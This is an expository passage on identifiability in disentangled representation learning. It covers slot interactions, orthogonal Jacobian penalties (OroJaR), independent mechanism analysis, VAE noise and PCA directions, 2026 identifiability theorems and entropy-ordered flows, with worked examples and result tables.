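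Suppose a generator's units are grouped into slots, a term from object-centric learning, with one slot per concept. The assumption is that, for some n, different slots have interactions of order n at most, but any two parts that make up a slot have higher-order interactions. The second condition must also hold after any invertible linear mixing within a slot.

Brady and colleagues proved for n = 0, 1 and 2 that an invertible model whose slots interact at most at order n will recover the true slots. The proof requires a condition on the derivatives similar to sufficient nonlinearity, and mild conditions on which combinations of factors occur. With n = 1, the result is similar to the theorem on additive decoders. With n = 2, the generator can also contain products of units from different slots. If the interaction limits hold for all codes, including those outside the training data, a model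 that recovers the slots also generates new combinations of them correctly.

The theorem applies only to separating concepts from each other, not to separating the units within a concept. The position and size of a disc can interact in complex ways, so on this view they may belong in the same slot, where any mixture of the two would be acceptable.

Penalising third derivatives would be far too slow for images, so Brady and colleagues used a transformer decoder in which each pixel distributes its attention over the slots. They penalised, for every pair of slots, the product of a pixel's attention weights on the two slots. This penalty is zero only if each pixel attends to a single slot, so it pushes the model towards order 0, although the theorem allows higher orders. The connection between attention and the derivatives is only approximate. They combined the penalty with a VAE's KL term, which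 discourages the model from using more units than it needs.

They tested the model on two sets of pictures with several objects, Sprites and CLEVR6. To see whether several slots affect the same pixel, they found the slot to which each pixel is most sensitive and calculated that slot's share of the pixel's total sensitivity. They then averaged this share over all pixels. The score is 100% if every pixel depends on only one slot.

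| Training | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 57.0% | 54.8% |
| With attention penalty | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| With KL term | 92.8% | 80.3% |
| With both | 95.0% | 83.8% |

The KL term accounted for most of the improvement, and the attention penalty alone did not help on CLEVR6. Brady and colleagues found that training with the KL term alone sometimes lowered the attention penalty, which may be why adding the penalty made only a small difference.

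A model with slot attention and a decoder that draws each slot separately scored higher on CLEVR6, at 95.3%, but unlike the regularised transformer, it could not draw reflections of one object in another. A model should not get a perfect score on images with such reflections, because a pixel that shows a reflection depends on two objects.

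## Orthogonal Jacobians: latent units that change the output in different directions

The Hessian penalty limits how much one unit can alter another unit's effect. Another way to restrict the generator is to compare the effects themselves and require each unit to change the picture in its own direction. A picture of 4,096 pixels is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and raising unit i slightly moves that point along column i of the Jacobian. The condition is that these columns are perpendicular at every code:

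Σ (∂Gp/∂zi) · (∂Gp/∂zj) = 0 for all i ≠ j,

where the sum runs over the pixels p. The columns may have any length.

In the disc example, let a be the aligned code's column for position and b its column for size. Their pixel-by-pixel products are positive along the disc's right edge and negative along the left, where a is negative. These products sum to zero, so the aligned code meets the condition. The rotated code's columns are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, and their dot product is (|a|² − |b|²)/2. If s1 and s2 are both in pixels, with s2 as the radius, |b|² is twice |a|², and the angle between the rotated columns is about 109 degrees. The rotated code meets the condition only if a and b are equally long, which would happen if s1 moved the disc √2 pixels for every pixel that s2 added to its radius.

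### How this differs from a diagonal Hessian

Polar coordinates pass the Jacobian test and fail the Hessian test. They turn a radius r and an angle θ into the point

G(r, θ) = (r cos θ, r sin θ).

The Jacobian of the function (r cos θ, r sin θ) has columns (cos θ, sin θ) and (−r sin θ, r cos θ), whose dot product is zero. The mixed second derivative is (−sin θ, cos θ), which is never zero, because a point further from the centre moves faster as the angle changes. The function (z1 + z2, z2) is linear, so all its second derivatives are zero, but its Jacobian columns, (1, 0) and (1, 1), meet at 45 degrees.

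The two conditions can also favour different codes for the same pictures. For a disc whose position and radius vary by the same number of pixels, the Hessian penalty favours the rotated code, whereas requiring perpendicular Jacobian columns favours the aligned one. For the white bar from the previous section, the Hessian penalty favours a code that stores the two edge positions. Both this code and one that stores the bar's centre and half-width satisfy the Jacobian condition, so it does not distinguish between them.

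### OroJaR

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, turned the condition into a penalty for GANs, called OroJaR:

L = Σd Σi≠j [ (∂Gd/∂zi) · (∂Gd/∂zj) ]²,

where Gd is the output of layer d. As with the Hessian penalty, random signs avoid the need to calculate the whole matrix. For a vector v of random signs, the variance of |Jv|² is twice the inner sum. Two runs of the generator are enough to approximate Jv:

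Jv ≈ [G(z + εv) − G(z)] / ε.

For the map (z1 + z2, z2), |Jv|² is 5 when v = (1, 1) and 1 when v = (1, −1), so the variance is 4. For polar coordinates, |Jv|² is 1 + r² for every v, so the variance is zero.

Wei and colleagues argue that their penalty suits factors such as shape, size and rotation, which affect many of the same pixels. Their penalty allows positive and negative products at different pixels to cancel, as they do for the disc, whereas the Hessian penalty acts on each output separately.

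The OroJaR paper also argues that its method indirectly makes the Hessian diagonal. It writes the squared mixed derivative as a combination of products between Jacobian columns at neighbouring latent codes, divided by the square of the step δ, and treats each product as close to zero. The argument fails for polar coordinates, whose Jacobian columns are orthogonal. Two of the products are about r·δ, and they differ by about δ². Dividing that difference by δ² gives about 1, however small the step, so the mixed derivative is not zero.

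The experiments used a ProGAN with 12 latent units, as the Hessian penalty experiments did, and a smaller GAN for dSprites. The main score was variation predictability, which is high when the changes caused by different units are easy to tell apart. The comparison included SeFa, which takes its directions from a singular value decomposition of a trained generator's first layer. These directions make the Jacobian's columns exactly perpendicular at that layer, but not necessarily at later ones.

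| Data set | ProGAN | SeFa | Hessian penalty | OroJaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and shoes | 15.5 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| CLEVR-Simple | 27.2 | 58.4 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| CLEVR-Complex | 25.5 | 30.9 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| CLEVR-U | 40.2 | 42.0 | 79.2 | 90.7 |

Path length also fell, from 39.7 with the Hessian penalty to 6.7 with OroJaR on CLEVR-Simple. OroJaR's image quality was better than the Hessian penalty's on three of these data sets but worse on CLEVR-Complex, where its FID was 10.7 and the Hessian penalty's was 7.1. On dSprites, OroJaR appeared to separate all five factors and leave the spare sixth unit inactive, while the Hessian penalty mixed rotation with position and size with shape.

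These results are suggestive, but the comparison has weaknesses. The variation predictability score does not measure whether units match the true factors, so two units that each mix position and size could still score well if their effects look different. Wei and colleagues removed the normalisation and activation function after the generator's first layer because this helped their method. They report one model per data set, although random seeds can matter more than the choice of method.

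The score on dSprites also depended on which layers were penalised. It was 30.9 without the penalty, between 35.0 and 50.2 with the penalty on a single layer, and 54.7 with it on the first four layers. Adding the fifth lowered it to 52.3. Wei and colleagues instead searched for directions in an already trained BigGAN. The directions they found for rotating a dog and squashing its nose were almost identical to those found with the Hessian penalty, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. They suggest that the trained generator limits what either method can find.

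### Independent mechanism analysis

The OroJaR paper gave no theory of when perpendicular columns recover the true factors. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) approached the same condition from causal inference. They give the example of several microphones recording several speakers at a party. Each speaker's position affects the recordings, and the speakers are unlikely to have arranged their positions to suit one another. They therefore assume that the factors influence the data through unrelated mechanisms, and express this as perpendicular columns. They justify this partly by noting that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular.

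They measure violations with a contrast:

C = Σ log |∂G/∂zi| − log |det J|,

averaged over the codes. The first term is the logarithm of the volume of a box whose sides are as long as the columns. The second is the logarithm of the volume that the columns actually enclose. The two are equal only if the columns are perpendicular. For (z1 + z2, z2), the columns have lengths 1 and √2 and enclose an area of 1, so the contrast is ln √2, or about 0.35. Rescaling a unit does not change the contrast. The OroJaR penalty, in contrast, falls by a factor of 10,000 if a layer's activations shrink tenfold.

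Gresele and colleagues proved that the contrast detects two well-known kinds of false solution. One is the Darmois construction, which produces independent units from any data. For each example, the first unit is the share of examples with a lower first measurement. The second is the share with a lower second measurement among examples with the same first measurement, and so on. These units are independent even if they mix all the factors, but the contrast is above zero whenever the measurements depend on one another.

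The other false solution is the mixed code from the impossibility theorem, which relies on a rotation. For this case, the proof requires a conformal generator, which preserves all angles and so has Jacobian columns of equal length at each code, and a non-Gaussian factor that the rotation mixes with others. If all the factors are Gaussian and the generator only rotates them, the false solution also has a contrast of zero.

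Gresele and colleagues tested the contrast by training normalising flows, which are invertible networks that give the exact probability of each data point, on artificial data with five and seven factors. Adding the contrast to the flows' training objective brought the learned units closer to the true factors. The researchers did not prove that perpendicular columns are enough to identify the factors in general.

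### Why the noise in a VAE favours perpendicular columns

The same condition helps explain why β-VAEs often find the aligned code even when neither the prior nor the total correlation distinguishes it from the rotated one. Burgess and colleagues had suggested that the encoder's independent noise was responsible. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) worked out how the noise does this in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*.

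In the earlier β-VAE example, an error e adds 50e² to the reconstruction loss if it is in position and 5e² if it is in size. At β = 1, the aligned code's error variances of 0.01 and 0.1 add 0.5 each, or 1 in total. The KL term depends on the product of the two variances, here 0.001. In the rotated code, each unit affects both factors, so an error variance v in one unit adds 27.5v. To carry the same information as the aligned code, each unit needs a variance of about 0.032, which brings the total reconstruction loss to 1.74. Even after the noise variances are re-optimised for the rotated code, its full objective is 0.55·β nats per picture worse, so raising β strengthens the preference for the aligned code.

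In general, for a fixed KL term, the least loss that the noise can add depends on the product of the lengths of the Jacobian's columns. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume that the columns enclose, so the product is smallest when the columns are perpendicular. If errors in position and size add equally to the loss, both codes have perpendicular columns and the noise adds the same loss to each.

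Rolínek and colleagues proved this for VAEs in which each unit is either almost free of noise or ignored by the decoder, and found that their models met this condition for over 90% of training. For a linear decoder, the preferred axes are those of principal component analysis (PCA), the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. These axes may not match the factors a person has in mind.

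The explanation depends on the encoder's noise being independent across units. If the noise can be correlated, the encoder can rotate it together with the code, so training doesn't favour the original code over the rotated one. Rolínek and colleagues trained a model with correlated noise on dSprites. A score similar to the mutual information gap fell from 0.33 with independent noise to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of an autoencoder without noise. The distance of the decoder's Jacobian from having perpendicular columns rose from 0.76 to 1.73, compared with 1.86 for a random decoder.

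Simon and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026. They replaced the β-VAE's independent noise with a distribution produced by a flow, which can represent dependence between units, and kept the architecture and the pressure towards the prior. Over ten seeds, average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D. The flow also makes the encoder's distribution more flexible in other ways, so the test does not perfectly isolate the effect of perpendicularity, but both experiments suggest the same cause. Independence still seems to help, because FactorVAE and β-TCVAE had higher average DCI scores than the β-VAE on both data sets.

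*Embrace the Gap* (2022) connects VAEs to independent mechanism analysis. In Simon and colleagues' summary, independent noise makes the rows of the encoder's Jacobian perpendicular. When there is little noise, the decoder approximately inverts the encoder, so the columns of the decoder's Jacobian become perpendicular.

### The 2026 identifiability theorems

Simon and colleagues, who define factors by their perpendicular effects, prove that the data determine these factors, up to order and a one-to-one rescaling of each, under the following assumptions:

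- The data lie on a surface with as many dimensions as there are factors. The generator is one-to-one and real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every code.
- The columns of the Jacobian are perpendicular at every code, in the true generator and in every model that competes with it.
- No two of these models differ by a purely joint variation, a condition explained below.
- The generator stays regular at the ends of each factor's range. The output does not go to infinity, and no factor loses its effect.
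- Either the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, or each has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur.

The second version of the last assumption allows factors to be correlated, as long as every combination of their values is possible. Simon and colleagues use the example of a ball on a field. Its position can be described by coordinates (x, y) or by its distance and angle from the centre, and both descriptions give a Jacobian with perpendicular columns. On a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so only (x, y) meets the assumption. On a circular field, every distance can occur with every angle, except that the angle has no effect at the centre. The assumption resembles the energy condition of Dorrell and colleagues, which also depends on the corners of the data.

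The condition on joint variation is harder to interpret. At any picture, each of two competing models has a set of perpendicular directions, and a rotation R turns one set into the other. The condition requires that if, at some code, changing any single unit leaves R constant to every order of derivative, then changing several units together must also leave it constant. A rotation by the angle z1·z2 breaks this condition at the origin, because the angle is zero along both axes but not away from them. Simon and colleagues justify the condition by saying that such a joint effect would be a mechanism that belongs to no single factor.

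The proof uses this rule to extend the result from the boundary to the interior. After rescaling, the possible codes fill a cube. The map from one model's code to the other's sends faces to faces and edges to edges, so along each edge R can only reorder the units or flip their signs. R is therefore constant along every edge that meets at a given corner. The rule makes all of R's other derivatives at that corner zero as well, and because R is real-analytic, it must be constant throughout the cube.

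The rule excludes some pairs of generators with perpendicular columns. For example, if we treat (z1, z2) as a complex number z, a generator with derivative e^(z²/2) has perpendicular columns, but it rotates directions by z1·z2 relative to a generator that outputs z unchanged. The theorem therefore does not cover the set of all generators with perpendicular columns, and examining a single generator is not enough to check the assumption.

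### Which assumption excludes the rotated Gaussian code

For two Gaussian factors, requiring the Jacobian's columns to be perpendicular is enough to rule out the rotated code if the columns have different lengths, as they usually do for the disc. If the lengths are equal, another assumption is needed. Simon and colleagues assume that at most one factor is Gaussian, as in linear independent component analysis. But the theorem recovers factors only up to a rescaling, and a nonlinear rescaling can make any continuous factor Gaussian or a Gaussian factor non-Gaussian.

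Suppose s1 and s2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the generator converts each to a Gaussian value:

G(s1, s2) = (Φ⁻¹(s1), Φ⁻¹(s2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below x. The columns are perpendicular, and neither factor is Gaussian. Now use the mixed code from the impossibility theorem. Its units are again independent and uniform, and its generator is the same as G followed by a rotation of the output, so the columns remain perpendicular. The assumption that excludes this pair is regularity at the boundary, because G goes to infinity as either factor approaches 0 or 1.

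Polar coordinates give another example, which Gresele and colleagues mention in a footnote. If the distance from the origin has the right distribution and the angle is uniform, x and y are independent Gaussians. The polar and Cartesian codes then both have independent units and perpendicular Jacobian columns. The regularity assumption excludes the polar code because the angle has no effect at the origin.

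Like the result on additive decoders, the result of Simon and colleagues is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because they restrict the generator in several ways. They nevertheless write that it "directly challenges the widely accepted impossibility result". The 2026 theorems provide one set of the extra assumptions Locatello and colleagues had called for.

### Tests with 720 flows

Simon and colleagues tested the theorems by training 720 normalising flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The factors were either independent or dependent, but every combination of their values could occur. The generators' Jacobians had perpendicular columns by construction, and half the generators were not conformal. Half the flows used the contrast from independent mechanism analysis, and each setting had 30 runs.

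Flows without the contrast fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Adding the contrast often brought them close to recovering the factors, and worked about equally well whether the factors were independent or dependent. The table gives averages for six independent factors and includes two kinds of VAE for comparison.

| Model | Mean correlation coefficient | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
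| Flow without the contrast | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Flow with the contrast | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| VAE | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.89 | 0.68 |

During training, the learned codes sometimes folded over themselves, especially with nine factors, so Simon and colleagues added a loss that kept points near the boundary within the expected range. This loss requires some knowledge of the data's domain. For independent factors, the paper's main text describes a Gaussian prior for the flows, but its appendix describes a logistic one. The difference matters because rotation changes a logistic prior, so it already favours some axes. That prior was clearly not enough by itself, since the flows without the contrast failed.

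### Do real images meet the conditions?

The original independent mechanism analysis assumed equal numbers of measurements and factors, but pictures have far more pixels than factors. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to data on a surface within a larger space and showed that it still excludes several kinds of false solution. The method's other conditions are hard to meet even for simple pictures.

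Whether the columns are perpendicular depends on how we describe the factors and frame the picture. A bar's centre and width give perpendicular columns, but its left edge and width do not, because changing either one moves the right edge. If the left half of a disc lies outside the picture, the two products no longer cancel, and the columns for position and size meet at about 26 degrees instead of 90. In photographs of faces, smiling and opening the mouth both change the pixels around the lips, and the products need not cancel.

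Regularity is also easy to violate. A disc that shrinks to nothing no longer has a visible position, and turning a square by 90 degrees gives the same picture. Shape in dSprites is a category, so the image has no derivative with respect to it. Collections of real photographs may also lack some combinations of factors.

Simon and colleagues respond that perpendicularity is part of how they define a factor, so it does not need to be checked in each data set. On that view, the theorem describes when the data determine factors of this kind, but people may still want different ones. They also acknowledge that calculating the full Jacobian at every training step takes too much computation for images.

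### Entropy-ordered flows

In February 2026, Galperin and Köthe extended the contrast to photographs, training on celebrity images with 2,352 or 12,288 values each. Their entropy-ordered flows estimate the contrast from random samples, and training them takes about 2.5 times as much computation as training an ordinary flow. A flow has as many units as each input has values, so there is no need to choose the size of the code in advance.

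After training, they rank the units by entropy. Each unit's entropy is a constant plus the average of log |∂G/∂zi|, so units that change the picture more rank higher. Keeping only the top units turns the flow into an autoencoder with an adjustable code length. If the decoder is linear, the best solution is PCA, and the ranking matches the usual ranking by explained variance.

The main result is that up to 150 features reappeared when Galperin and Köthe retrained the model from different seeds, compared with at most 16 for variants of the β-VAE and none for ordinary flows. Some features, such as head pose, affected the whole picture, while others, such as the direction of the eyes, affected only a small area. The most local one changed just 3% of the pixels, although the training objective doesn't reward locality.

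These flows use a Gaussian prior, so rotating the codes does not change their distribution. Only the contrast favours particular axes, and units with equal column lengths can still rotate into one another without penalty. Galperin and Köthe also conjecture that generators with perpendicular columns and independent units cannot represent every data distribution, so they penalise departures from perpendicularity instead of forbidding them.

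Stability across runs is a weaker result than recovering known factors, as Simon and colleagues did with artificial data. If head pose and lighting are correlated in the photographs, every run could learn the same mixture of the two. Galperin and Köthe describe their interpretations of the features as tentative, and the true values of the factors in the photographs are not available to check them against.
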